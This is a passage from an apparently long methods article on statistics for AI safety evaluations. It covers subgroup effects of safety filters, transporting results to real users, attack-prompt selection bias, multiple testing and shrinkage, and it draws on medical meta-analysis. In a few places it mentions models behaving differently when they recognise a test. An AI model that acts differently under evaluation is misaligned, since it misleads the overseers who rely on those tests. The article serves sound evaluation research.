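A learner can only find groups that the recorded characteristics describe. Suppose a filter lowers the rate of harm by 20 percentage points for healthy users and raises it by 10 for ill ones, but no tester records who is ill. If 20% of users are ill in one evaluation and 60% in another, the filter will appear to reduce harm by 14 points in the first and 2 in the second. A learner that knows which evaluation each record came from will detect this difference, but it can't attribute the difference to illness or show that the filter harms ill users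 in both evaluations. Kempermann's study of advice for vulnerable users suggests that circumstances like illness often matter and that prompts often leave them out. Testers can address this by collecting the missing information or writing test cases that specify it.

Mismatched definitions of a characteristic are as much of a problem here as with published tables. When some evaluations did not record a characteristic, the analyst has to leave it out, drop those evaluations or fill in the missing values by assumption. Brantner and colleagues did not test any of these options in their comparison.

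A learner also cannot correct scores that mean different things. An evaluation label absorbs only errors that affect every group equally, so a judge's weakness in one language still looks like a real interaction. Flexible learners may be especially likely to mistake such errors for effects. If a judge tends to overlook harmful content that follows a warning, a forest may pick out the topics on which the filtered model gives the most warnings and estimate that the filter works best there. Before accepting a newly found group, the analyst should have people label some of its responses from both arms.

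## Applying the result to real users when the prompt sets differ

An intervention's effect on a group depends on what the group asks about, so the measured effect depends on which prompts the tester chose. Suppose a filter lowers the rate of harmful answers to Yoruba speakers by 12 percentage points on topic 1 and raises it by 6 points on topic 2. A developer whose Yoruba prompts are 90% topic 1 finds that the filter lowers the overall rate by 10.2 points. Another developer, whose prompts are only 20% topic 1, finds that it raises the rate by 2.4 points. Each result is correct for that developer's prompts. If real Yoruba speakers ask about the two topics equally often, the filter lowers the rate for them by 3 points. Neither developer measured this, and a plain average of their results gives a reduction of 3.9 points.

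A different mix of topics for each group can also create a false interaction within one evaluation. Suppose the filter has the same two effects in English, and a tester's English prompts are 90% topic 1 while the Yoruba prompts are 20% topic 1. The filter will seem to work 12.6 points less well for Yoruba speakers, although its effect on each topic is the same in both languages. Comparing groups within an evaluation removes differences between testers, but not differences between the prompts one tester wrote for each group.

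### Four conditions

Dahabreh and colleagues set out the conditions under which a collection of trials gives the average effect in a named target population. For AI evaluations, they amount to four:

1. **Valid comparison.** Within each evaluation, the two arms differ only in the intervention.
2. **Same intervention.** Every evaluation tested the version that real users will get, and being in a test does not itself change the outcome.
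3. **Equal conditional effects.** Among prompts with the same recorded characteristics x, the average effect is the same in every evaluation and in the target population.
4. **Overlap.** Every combination of characteristics in the target population also occurs in the evaluations.

The third condition concerns only effects, so it can hold even if one evaluation has a higher rate of harmful answers than another in both arms. A stronger version requires the rates themselves to match. It lets the analyst estimate the rate in each arm for real users as well as the difference between arms, but it is less plausible for AI evaluations because the rates depend heavily on the judge and the number of attempts.

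The evaluations can meet the fourth condition together, even if none of them covers every kind of request. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and robust methods for causally interpretable meta-analysis*, give the example of two trials of the same blood pressure drugs, one in patients with mild disease and the other in patients with severe disease. Neither trial covers a population with both kinds of patient, but together they do. The analyst must then assume that each trial's result holds for the matching part of the population.

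Separately built prompt sets can break all four conditions:

| Condition | How prompt sets break it | Can the data reveal the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid comparison | A tester keeps prompts that once succeeded against the unprotected system and counts those old successes as one arm | Yes, if the tester reruns that arm |
| Same intervention | Each developer tunes the filter on its own prompts, or the model behaves differently when it recognises a test | Partly, with new prompts and real requests |
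| Equal conditional effects | The sets differ in something nobody recorded, or invented users write differently from real ones | Sometimes, if the evaluations disagree; not if they all share the same error |
| Overlap | Users ask about a topic that no tester included | Yes, if someone records the topics of real requests |

### Three estimators

To apply the results to real users, an analyst needs the records from the evaluations and a random sample of real requests. The sample must include each request's characteristics, such as its language and topic, but it doesn't need answers or safety scores.

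For prompts run in both arms, let d_i again be the difference between the two scores. The outcome-model estimator first uses the evaluations to fit a model, Δ̂(x), that predicts the effect from the characteristics. It then averages the predictions over the n₀ real requests:

(1/n₀) Σ_real Δ̂(x_i)

The weighting estimator keeps the measured differences but counts some prompts more than others:

(1/n₀) Σ_tested w(x_i) d_i, where w(x) = (1 − p(x))/p(x)

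The analyst merges the evaluation records with the sample of real requests. Here p(x) is the share of the merged records with characteristics x that come from the evaluations. Requests of a type that is common in real use but rare in the evaluations get large weights.

Suppose each of the two developers above tested 1,000 Yoruba prompts, for a combined 1,100 on topic 1 and 900 on topic 2. The analyst has 1,000 real requests, 500 on each topic. The outcome model predicts −12 for topic 1 and +6 for topic 2, which average −3 over the real requests. The weights are 500/1,100 for topic 1 and 500/900 for topic 2, and the weighted average of the differences is also −3.

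With many characteristics, the analyst has to model the effects or the weights, and either model may be wrong. The doubly robust estimator uses both:

(1/n₀) [ Σ_real Δ̂(x_i) + Σ_tested w(x_i) (d_i − Δ̂(x_i)) ]

The second sum corrects the outcome model by the amount it missed on the tested prompts. Suppose the model wrongly predicts −5 for every prompt. It is then off by −7 points on topic 1 and +11 on topic 2. With the right weights, these errors average +2, and adding 2 to −5 gives the correct −3. If the weights are wrong but the model is right, the errors average zero and the answer is again −3. With both the bad model and equal weights of 0.5, the result is −3.9, the same as the plain average.

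In a trial where each user is in only one arm, the analyst fits a separate outcome model for each arm and divides each user's weight by the chance of being assigned to that arm. Dahabreh and colleagues simulated this kind of data with three trials and a correct model for every estimator. All three estimators had little bias. The outcome-model estimator was the most precise, followed by the doubly robust estimator, and the weighting estimator was much less precise than either. An analyst who uses the doubly robust estimator therefore gives up some precision for protection against a wrong outcome model.

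#### Human ratings

The same idea can improve human ratings of AI systems. Correcting an LLM judge with human labels normally requires a random sample of labelled responses, but raters may differ from a product's users or skip disturbing content. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) combines weights that adjust for these two problems with a model that predicts human ratings. The model's inputs include a score from a language model told to rate as a person of a certain age or background would. The real ratings correct this simulated rater's errors.

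In the paper's simulations, the method's confidence intervals stayed reliable under stronger sampling bias than existing methods' intervals did. The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike, whichever population they belong to. It estimates the quality of one system, so an analyst studying an intervention would apply it to each arm.

#### A test with a known answer

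Dahabreh and colleagues tested the outcome-model and weighting estimators on HALT-C, a trial of a hepatitis C drug at ten research centres. They treated the largest centre, with 202 patients, as the target population and used the other nine, with 772 patients, to predict the drug's effect there. The outcome was each patient's platelet count after nine months, in thousands. The outcome-model estimate of the drug's effect was −43.7 and the weighting estimate was −42.4, both close to the −45.7 from the largest centre's own randomised comparison.

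This was a fairly easy test because all the centres belonged to one trial. Predictions from single centres were less consistent, partly because some had few patients. An analyst of AI evaluations could run a harder version by hiding the results of the evaluation closest to real use and predicting them from the others.

Adjusting for the mix of requests also changes how to judge whether evaluations agree. The usual test for heterogeneity would compare −10.2 with +2.4 and show a large difference. Weighting each developer's prompts to match real requests makes both results −3. Dahabreh and colleagues recommend comparing these adjusted results, since the original ones can differ even when all four conditions hold.

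### Reporting the effect for each group

An analyst may want to report effects by language alone but still needs to adjust for topic. *Generalizing conditional average treatment effects from nested randomized trials* (Wen, Dahabreh and Chiu, 2026) separates the characteristics that define the groups from those used to make the trial resemble the target population. This is useful when some characteristics, such as a patient's insurance status, matter for the adjustment but would be a poor or unfair basis for decisions.

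Like the QR-learner, their method regresses substitutes for the unknown effects on people's characteristics. It calculates the substitutes using every recorded characteristic, but the regression includes only the characteristics that define the groups. For a filter, the calculation would use language, topic and amount of detail, while the regression would use only language.

Wen and colleagues applied the method to a trial of heart surgery in which 731 of 1,686 eligible patients had agreed to random assignment. They estimated that surgery lowered the risk of death within ten years by 27 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 46) among all eligible patients with a previous heart attack and a weak heart that pumped out only 40% of its blood with each beat. For patients with equally weak hearts and no previous heart attack, the estimate was almost the same, but the interval ran from a reduction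 of 87 points to an increase of 35. When a trial has little data on a group, as here, adjusting for the target population does not make up for it.

The method covers a single trial whose participants came from a known list of eligible people. A comparable case in AI would be a filter trial on a random or self-selected part of one product's users. *Efficient estimation of subgroup treatment effects using multi-source data* (2024) uses several data sources to estimate effects for subgroups of a population that may be separate from all of them.

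#### Using published summaries

Other testers may share only averages. *Integrate Meta-analysis into Specific Study (InMASS) for Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effect* describes how to use such summaries when the analyst has individual records from one trial in the target population:

1. Fit a meta-regression that relates the published results to the average characteristics of each trial.
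2. Generate artificial records whose means and variances match the published ones.
3. Weight these records to resemble the people in the target trial.
4. Combine them with the target trial's real records in a weighted regression.

In simulations, borrowing both arms from other trials made the estimates considerably more accurate than using the target trial alone, especially when that trial was small. But the simulated trials all followed the same relationship between characteristics and outcomes. The meta-regression in the first step compares trials with one another, so real differences between testers could introduce aggregation bias. The artificial records also can't restore detail missing from the published averages, such as the effect on one topic in one language. The method is designed for continuous outcomes and would need to be modified for yes-or-no safety labels.

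### Characteristics that nobody recorded

If the two developers did not record topic, no estimator can recover the −3. The data would show only that one set of Yoruba prompts gave −10.2 and another +2.4, not which set is more like real use. In this simple example, if the developers published each topic's share of both prompt sets, the analyst could calculate the two topic effects from those shares and the two results. Without the shares, the analyst may be able to label the topics afterwards if the testers kept the prompts.

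Recorded characteristics often leave much of the variation unexplained. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, examined 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories around the world repeated the same psychology experiments. They used the results at one site to predict those at another, adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education and political views. The prediction intervals missed the second site's result too often. The laboratories followed shared procedures, but separate AI evaluations usually have less in common.

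More encouragingly, Jin and colleagues also found that the unexplained difference between two sites was often no larger than the difference in their recorded characteristics, once both were on a suitable standard scale. Intervals widened to allow for an unexplained difference of that size were reliable, and narrower than those from a worst-case analysis. But Jin and colleagues limit this finding to studies whose differences arise from many small, accidental causes, so it may not apply to prompt sets that testers deliberately designed to attack a system in different ways.

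#### What agreement between evaluations can show

If the evaluations' results still differ after adjustment, at least one condition has failed. Matching results are weaker evidence that the conditions hold, because every evaluation may have the same error. For example, if all the developers test only correctly spelled prompts and the filter works less well on misspelled ones, their results could match perfectly and still be too favourable.

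Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies*, propose an informal, exploratory test of whether the adjusted results agree. In simulations with three trials, the test detected a missing characteristic of moderate importance 65% of the time with 1,000 people per trial, but only 38% of the time with 500. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest treating p-values up to 0.10 or 0.15 as a warning, instead of the usual 0.05.

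Liu and colleagues then used 14 groups of American children to predict how second-hand smoke during pregnancy affected birth weight in a fifteenth group, in Colorado. They predicted a loss of 455 grams, while a direct estimate from the Colorado data was 45 grams. They consider a loss of more than 450 grams unlikely. The test, which used the three groups most suitable for it, gave a p-value of 0.109, so an analyst who had only that test and the usual threshold would have seen no reason to doubt the prediction.

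These studies observed people's exposure to smoke rather than assigning it, so other biases may have contributed to the error. AI testers can avoid those biases, but they can just as easily leave out an important characteristic.

#### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis shows how large a hidden difference would have to be to change the conclusion. Dahabreh and colleagues suggest adding an assumed bias, u, to the estimated effect. With an estimate of −3 points, the filter would be harmful on average if its effect were more than 3 points worse on real requests than on test prompts with the same recorded characteristics. The analyst cannot estimate u from the data, so they should try a range of values and ask people who know the users which are plausible.

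Liu and colleagues derive the bias from the weights:

bias = Cov(w − w*, τ)

Here w is a record's weight, w* is the weight it would have if the analyst knew the missing characteristic, and τ is the effect on that record. In the Yoruba example without topic labels, every prompt has a weight of 1 on this scale, but the correct weights are 0.91 for topic 1 and 1.11 for topic 2. The covariance is −0.9, which equals the gap between the plain average of −3.9 and the true value of −3.

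The formula shows that a missing characteristic matters only if it is both unevenly represented in the tests and related to the effect. Liu and colleagues use it to describe the bias with three quantities: how much the missing characteristic would change the weights, how closely those changes follow the individual effects, and how much the effects vary. Medical researchers can only put an upper limit on the third. A tester who runs each prompt many times in both arms can estimate it, which should give a tighter limit on the bias.

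### Requests that nobody tested

Suppose 20% of real Yoruba requests concern a third topic that no developer tested, and the rest are split evenly between topics 1 and 2. The tested topics contribute 0.4 × (−12) + 0.4 × 6 = −2.4 points to the overall effect. The effect on the third topic could be anything from −100 to +100 points, so the overall effect lies between −22.4 and +17.6 points.

Testing more prompts on topics 1 and 2 would not narrow this range. An analyst could narrow it by assuming that the third topic's effect lies between the effects for the other two, which gives an overall effect between −4.8 and −1.2. But this assumption would rule out an unusual problem with the filter on the new topic, and checking for such a problem may be the main reason to test that topic.

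Product logs can narrow the range with fewer assumptions. Suppose the filter is already in use, and reviewers find that 5% of answers on the third topic are harmful. The filter cannot have raised the rate by more than 5 points, because the rate without it cannot be below zero. The overall effect is therefore between −21.4 and −1.4 points, so the filter helps Yoruba speakers on average even if it does some harm on this topic. If the developer can also run the requests without the filter, it can measure the effect directly instead of estimating a range.

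A small amount of testing on a topic satisfies the overlap condition but may leave the topic's effect very uncertain. At the rates in Afrasyab's medical evaluation, 20 pairs would give a standard error of about 12 points for the third topic's effect. Since the topic makes up a fifth of real requests, this alone would add an error of about 2.3 points to the overall effect, nearly as large as the effect itself. Gaps also become more common as the analyst adds characteristics. Five languages, ten topics and two levels of detail make 100 combinations, and many may have few prompts or none.

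### Prompts chosen because they once succeeded

Weighting cannot fix an invalid comparison. For example, a tester may try many attacks on the unprotected system, keep the ones that succeed, and run only those on the protected system. Because every kept attack succeeded once, the tester may count the unprotected system's attack success rate as 100%. But some of these attacks succeeded by luck and would fail on a second try even without the intervention.

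Suppose half the prompts in a group have a 90% chance of success against the unprotected system and the other half have a 10% chance. If the tester tries each prompt once and keeps those that succeed, the tester keeps nine prompts with a 90% chance for every one with a 10% chance. Their average chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If the intervention does nothing, the protected system's rate will be 82%, and the intervention will seem to have reduced harm by 18 points from the 100% recorded on the first attempt.

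Suppose the chances in another group are 60% and 40%. The average risk is again 50%, but the kept prompts have an average chance of 52%, so the same useless intervention seems to reduce harm by 48 points. An analyst comparing the two groups would find an interaction of 30 points where none exists.

If p is a prompt's chance of success on each attempt, the size of the false reduction is

E[p(1 − p)] / E[p]

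where E means the average over all the prompts before selection. The top of the fraction is half the rate at which two identical runs disagree. A group with a low average risk can therefore show a large false effect even if its results are fairly stable. If two runs disagree on 4% of prompts and the average risk is 10%, the false reduction is 20 points.

Trying harder to find successful prompts can make the problem worse. Suppose the tester keeps any prompt that succeeds at least once in ten attempts but tries it only once on the protected system. In the group with success chances of 90% and 10%, the false reduction grows from 18 to about 42 percentage points.

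These errors occur within every topic, so weighting by topic cannot remove them. The solution is to discard the results used for selection and run both arms again. The unprotected system will then also score 82% in one group and 52% in the other, and the estimated effect will be zero in both. The drop from 100% to the new rate is the size of the false effect that the original results would have produced.

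#### What fresh runs leave out

Fresh runs give a valid effect for the kept prompts, but these may include too few of the prompts where the intervention does harm. Suppose an intervention raises the chance of a harmful answer from 10% to 30% on the low-risk prompts in the first group and has no effect on the others. Across all the original prompts, the rate of harmful answers rises by 10 percentage points. Only a tenth of the kept prompts are low-risk, so fresh runs on them show a rise of 2 points.

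The tester could correct this by running each kept prompt many times to estimate p, then weighting the prompt by 1/p. But the set excludes any prompt that never succeeded against the unprotected system, and an intervention may cause new failures on those prompts. It is safer to keep a random sample of the rejected prompts as well.

In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes a test set built around cases where its existing models had not yet given ideal responses, because earlier tests had become too easy to show progress. It warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Such a set is useful for finding weaknesses, but a change in its error rate is not a reliable estimate of the change users will experience.

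### Interventions tuned on a developer's own prompts

Developers often improve a filter by studying the prompts on which it fails. If they then measure its effect on the same prompts, they will probably overestimate it. For example, a filter might reduce harmful answers by 12 points on the prompts used to tune it but by only 5 points on new ones.

Combining evaluations doesn't remove the bias that comes from tuning a filter on the same prompts used to test it. If several developers each do this with their own prompts, they may all find reductions of about 12 points, and their agreement will make the result look reliable. They will also have tested slightly different filters, and perhaps none of them is the one users get. Tuning can also create false interactions. If the developer tuned the filter only on the English prompts, only the English result will be too favourable, so part of the gap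 between English and Yoruba will disappear when the filter is tested on new English prompts.

If the developer records when it wrote each prompt and whether it used the prompt for tuning, the data can show whether the filter fits the old prompts too closely. A clear difference between results on old and new prompts of the same kind suggests that it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides some of this information. OpenAI updated it a few days after publication to clarify which of the alignment evaluations it had constructed after training, and to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. An outside tester's prompts are the best check, provided the developer has not seen them.

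### Invented users

Several of the studies described earlier used invented people, such as Kempermann's fictional users with health or money problems. Testers invent users because real conversations are private and some groups are hard to recruit. But an invented user labelled "in debt" may write very differently from a real person in debt, and the third condition requires the filter to have the same effect on both.

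Invented and real users are likely to differ in how much they reveal. Suppose a safety instruction reduces harmful financial advice by 15 points when users mention their debts and by 3 points when they don't. If every invented user mentions their debts, the evaluation will find a 15-point reduction. If only one real user in five does, the reduction for real users is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 points.

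A tester who records whether each prompt mentions debt can correct for this by weighting, as with topic. Differences in tone, spelling or trust in the system are harder to record. Several developers may also use the same language model to write their invented users, so their results could agree because the prompts share flaws. The tester can't detect this with invented users alone, and needs to run at least a small sample of requests from real people in the group through both arms to see whether the effect is similar.

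### Testing on real requests

These adjustments are less necessary when the test prompts come from the target population. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes how OpenAI takes real conversations, keeps all the earlier messages, and has an unreleased model write only the next response. Researchers count the failures and compare the predicted rate with the rate after release. Real prompts also make the model less likely to identify the conversation as a test.

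A developer could replay each conversation twice, with and without a safety intervention. Both arms would share the same earlier messages, so their responses could be compared in pairs, which is usually not possible in long conversations. However, this measures only the next response, and the earlier answers came from an older system. The developer would also need to sample extra conversations from small groups. If 1% of requests are in Yoruba, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about 100 of them.

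Outside testers rarely have access to such data, but they can use public conversations. OpenAI tested this approach with WildChat, a collection of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to release. For three of OpenAI's models, the rates of undesirable behaviour on WildChat were on average within about a factor of three of the rates in real use. If an intervention halves a rate from 1% to 0.5% in real use, but both rates are three times as high in the public data, the estimated reduction is 1.5 percentage points instead of 0.5, while the risk ratio is still correct. If the error differs with and without the intervention, both measures will be wrong.

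A developer can also run a small randomised trial on its own users and use larger datasets to make the result more precise. *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Jung and Yang, 2026) describes a method that, like the QR-learner, stays unbiased even if the larger dataset is misleading. When the two datasets contain different kinds of people, the method also needs correct weights to align them. It estimates the effect in the trial's own population, so the developer should enrol the users whom the decision will affect, including enough people from each group of interest.

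## Deciding whether a group is harmed

A poor estimated effect for a group may mean that the intervention works less well for that group than for others, does nothing for it, or harms it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

### Three claims about one group

In the invented example of evaluations A, B and C, a filter raised the rate of harmful answers for group L by 6 points in evaluation B. With 200 prompts per arm, the standard error of this estimate is 4.6 points.

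| Claim about group L | Evidence needed | Result in evaluation B |
|---|---|---|
| The filter works less well than in English | The interval for the interaction lies above zero | Established: +12 (2 to 22) |
| The filter does nothing | The whole interval for group L's effect lies close to zero, say within 2 points | Not established: +6 (−3 to +15) |
| The filter does harm | The whole interval for group L's effect lies above zero | Not established: +6 (−3 to +15) |

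Evaluation A found the same interaction, which makes it more certain that the filter works less well for group L. But A also found that the filter reduced harmful answers in group L by 8 points. Averaging A and B with equal weight gives an estimated effect on group L of −1 point (−7 to +5), so together they provide weaker evidence that the filter harms this group than B does alone.

Riley, Debray and colleagues (2020), in *Individual participant data meta-analysis to examine interactions*, call it a "fundamental error" to assume that an interaction means a treatment works for some people and not for others. They analysed ten trials of blood pressure drugs with 28,581 patients. The predicted reduction in systolic blood pressure was smaller for younger patients (8.4 mmHg at age 40, compared with 10.7 mmHg at age 55), but it was at least 5 mmHg at every age.

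A statistically non-significant interaction also does not show that groups respond alike. Few trials are large enough to detect interactions, and *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that interaction tests can give "a false sense of consistency".

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, tells researchers to ask whether effects differ between groups, not whether one group's result is significant. That is the right question for detecting an interaction (a difference in effect between groups), but a claim that an intervention protects most users and harms one group requires both a clear interaction and a clear harmful effect within that group.

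### How many prompts it takes

Suppose a tester runs N prompts in each arm and a share q of them come from the smaller group. Let σ² be the variance of one prompt's outcome, added over the two arms. It is 0.42 if 30% of answers are harmful in each arm. If σ² is the same in both groups, then

variance of the average effect = σ²/N

variance of the interaction = σ²/(qN) + σ²/((1 − q)N) = (σ²/N) × 1/[q(1 − q)]

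The interaction's variance is 4 times as large as the average effect's when the groups are equal, 6 times when the smaller group supplies 20% of the prompts, and 21 times when it supplies 5%. Riley and colleagues derive a formula that also covers characteristics such as age by replacing q(1 − q) with the variance of the characteristic.

Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes 4 times as many prompts as detecting the average effect itself when the two groups are equal in size, and 21 times as many when one group is 5% of the sample. Detecting an interaction half that large takes 16 times as many prompts for equal groups and 84 times as many for a 5% group. An evaluation just large enough to detect the average effect can therefore detect an interaction between equal groups only if the interaction is about twice the average effect.

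To detect harm within a group, the tester needs enough prompts from that group alone. For an 80% chance of detecting a harm of size δ with a 5% significance test, the number per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

Detecting a 3-point harm (δ = 0.03) with σ² = 0.42 requires about 3,660 prompts per arm from the group. A random sample would need about 73,000 prompts per arm to include that many from a 5% group, so writing extra prompts for the group requires far fewer in total. With its 200 prompts, Evaluation B had only a 26% chance of detecting a true harm of 6 points.

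Showing that the filter does nothing takes even more data. Even if the true effect is exactly zero, the tester needs about 11,000 prompts per arm for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval falls within 2 points of zero.

#### Savings from pairing

Running the same prompts in both arms reduces these numbers. Miller gives the formula for K runs per prompt in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₀²/K)/δ²

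Here ω² is the variance of the true effect from prompt to prompt, and σ₁² and σ₀² are the run-to-run variances with and without the intervention. Wang found that, with one run per prompt, pairing typically halves the total variance, which in this example would fall from 0.42 to 0.21. The table assumes that two thirds of the 0.21 is run-to-run noise.

| Design for detecting a 3-point harm | Different prompts needed | Responses needed |
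|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts in each arm | 7,320 | 7,320 |
| Same prompts, one run per arm | 1,830 | 3,660 |
| Same prompts, four runs per arm | 920 | 7,330 |
| Same prompts, ten runs per arm | 730 | 14,650 |

Running each prompt four times in each arm requires as many responses as the unpaired design but only an eighth as many prompts, which helps if native speakers have to write every prompt. Adding more runs reduces the number of prompts only slightly further, because more runs cannot reduce ω².

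Pairing may reduce the variance less for a safety intervention than for the pairs of models that Wang studied. In Afrasyab's test of a medical safety instruction, the variance was 0.27 with pairing and would have been 0.44 without it. At 0.27, detecting a 3-point harm takes about 2,400 pairs. ω² is large when an intervention's effect varies a lot between prompts, and such interventions are the most likely to fail a particular group.

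### Testing many groups

If a tester runs an independent test at the 5% level in each of 20 groups, and the intervention has no effect in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Half of false alarms suggest benefit rather than harm, so the chance of at least one false finding of harm is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40%.

The problem is serious even with a few characteristics. *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine* reports simulated trials in which one characteristic had a real interaction and three had none. With 400 patients per arm, the trials detected the real interaction 10% of the time and produced at least one false interaction 14% of the time.

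Two standard corrections start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This limits the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/20 and accepts every result up to the largest k that passes. It allows more false alarms but limits their expected share of the accepted results. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies either correction to all the comparisons between language models that a tester runs, including those the tester might not have reported.

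Correcting for the number of groups tested makes real harm harder to detect. If a tester requires a p-value below 0.05/20 in every group, 3,660 prompts per arm give only a 41% chance of detecting a 3-point harm, compared with 80% without the correction. Some medical researchers instead use a looser threshold. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* describes a trend towards testing interactions at the 10% level, because missing a real interaction may be worse than a false alarm. It also warns that testing many groups produces more false positives.

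AI testers can avoid much of this conflict by testing in two rounds. Suppose a tester uses one-sided tests for harm, first flagging groups at a lenient 10% level, then retesting only the flagged groups on new prompts at the 2.5% level. An unaffected group is flagged in both rounds 0.25% of the time, so the chance of any false alarm among 20 groups is about 5%. If one group suffers a 3-point harm, the tester needs about 75,000 prompts per arm on average for an 81% chance of finding it. A single round with the same false alarm rate and nearly the same chance of finding the harm needs about 124,000.

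### Pulling group estimates towards the average

A hierarchical model reduces false alarms by using the other groups' results to adjust each group's estimate. It treats the groups' true effects as scattered around a mean μ with standard deviation τ. For a group with result y and standard error s,

adjusted estimate = μ + [τ²/(τ² + s²)] × (y − μ)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it shrinks the distance between the group's result and the mean. Less precise results move more toward the mean.

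Take the +6 points for group L, with a standard error of 4.6, and suppose that the mean is −13 and the spread between groups is 5 points. The fraction in brackets is 0.54, so the adjusted estimate is −13 + 0.54 × 19, or about −2.7. The apparent harm has become a benefit. The outcome depends heavily on τ:

| Assumed spread between groups (τ) | Weight on the group's own result | Estimated effect | Probability of harm |
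|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 16% | −10.0 | Below 0.1% |
| 5 points | 54% | −2.7 | 21% |
| 10 points | 83% | +2.7 | 74% |
| No shrinkage | 100% | +6.0 | 90% |

A handful of groups provides little information about τ, so whether the filter appears to help or harm can depend on what the analyst assumes about τ. More data from the group would reduce this dependence. With 2,000 prompts per arm and a τ of 5, a result of +6 would shrink only to +4.5.

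#### For and against shrinkage

*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation in subgroups* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) simulated trials of 1,000 patients with 25 overlapping groups. In one scenario, the drug worked well overall but did nothing in a group containing 30% of the patients. This group had the worst ordinary estimate in 51% of trials and the worst shrunken estimate in 63% to 67%. Small groups often have extreme results by chance, and shrinkage pulls these toward the overall effect, which makes the group with the real problem easier to find.

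But shrinkage also made the drug look effective in the group where it did nothing. On average, the shrunken estimates showed the drug reducing the rate of disease progression or death by 9% to 21%, depending on the method. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect in only 73% to 93% of trials. The ordinary estimate was correct on average, and its intervals contained the true effect in 95% of trials.

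For whichever group had the worst result, the ordinary estimate exaggerated the problem, and its intervals contained the true value only 81% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% with shrinkage. The shrunken estimate is therefore better for a group that stood out among many, although the ordinary estimate is still better for a group that the tester named in advance.

Shrinkage also assumes that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, nobody had a reason to expect a particular group to do worse. A developer who tests a language because the model's training data contained little text in it has such a reason. Wolbers and colleagues let analysts exempt a group from shrinkage when there is a strong prior reason to expect a different effect. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) also describes methods that divide the groups into clusters and share information only among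 similar groups.

A strong prior assumption can overwhelm a small group's data. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give an invented example with two AI models and three tasks, one of which has only 200 questions. Using a hierarchical model, they correctly conclude that the second AI model is better, while a method without prior assumptions is inconclusive. However, their prior had as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task and already favoured the second model, 52.5% to 50%. On the 200-question task, the data had less than 5% of the weight. An analyst who assumed as confidently that a filter helps every group would need a lot of data from a group to discover that it doesn't help them.

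Wolbers and colleagues recommend showing shrunken estimates next to ordinary ones. In their reanalysis of a lymphoma trial, the new treatment reduced the rate of progression or death by 34% overall. Among low-risk patients, the ordinary estimate was a 17% increase, with an interval from a 37% reduction to a 119% increase. Shrinkage changed this estimate to a reduction of between 11% and 32%, depending on the settings. We cannot tell from the trial which estimate is closer to the truth, and a reader who saw only one would be too confident. An analyst of safety evaluations should report both, along with results for several values of τ.

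### Evaluations that share a model, judge or prompts

Pooling formulas usually treat the evaluations as independent, but several testers may use the same base model, judge or public collection of prompts. Suppose K evaluations have equal standard errors and each pair's errors have a correlation of r. Together they provide as much information as

K/(1 + (K − 1)r)

independent evaluations. With five evaluations and a correlation of 0.5, this is only 1.7. If each has a standard error of 3 points and they average a 3-point harm, the usual formula gives an interval from 0.4 to 5.6 points and the harm looks established. The correct interval is −1.6 to 7.6. Longjohn and colleagues make the same point about averages over benchmark tasks: assuming independence understates the variance when the results are positively correlated.

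Analysts with record-level data can correct for shared prompts by treating all copies and translations of a prompt as one cluster. Miller's formula for paired results adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ_clusters [ Σ_prompts (d_i − d̄) ]² )

Here d̄ is the average of the paired differences d_i. The correction for clustering can be large. On a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages, Miller found that the standard error of a model's score was 1.62 points with the correction and 0.86 without it. The 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones.

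Clustering cannot correct an error that every evaluation shares, such as a common judge's weakness in language L, so the analyst still needs a second judge or a sample of human labels. Similarly, if every tester used the same base model, the analyst can infer little about other models from their results. Fukui's safety instruction appeared to harm Japanese speakers in one of three models, and ten more evaluations of that model would not have shown how unusual it was.

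### Unpublished group results

Testers may measure an effect in a group but not publish it. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* describes this problem in medicine. In one comparison of grant applications with final reports, the reports omitted 103 of 149 planned subgroup analyses (69%), and 76% of the subgroup analyses they included were unplanned. In another comparison, 12% of 515 trials left out subgroup analyses planned in their protocols.

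Missing results cause bias if testers' decisions to publish depend on what they found. Suppose a filter raises harmful answers in group L by 3 points, and many testers each measure this with a standard error of 4.6 points. By chance, about a quarter of them will find a reduction. If only those testers publish their results for group L, the published effects will average −2.8 points, and the filter will appear to protect a group it harms. Pooling more of these results will make the wrong answer look more certain. The opposite bias arises if outside researchers publish mainly the failures they find.

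*CONSORT 2025* asks researchers to report which groups they examined and why, how many they had planned to examine, and each interaction with its confidence interval. An analyst of AI evaluations can ask every tester for the same information, including testers who recorded users' languages but published no results by language. If some do not answer, the analyst can calculate what the missing results would have to be to bring the overall effect to zero. For example, if three of five equally precise evaluations average −3 points, the two missing ones would have to average +4.5.

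### One characteristic standing in for another

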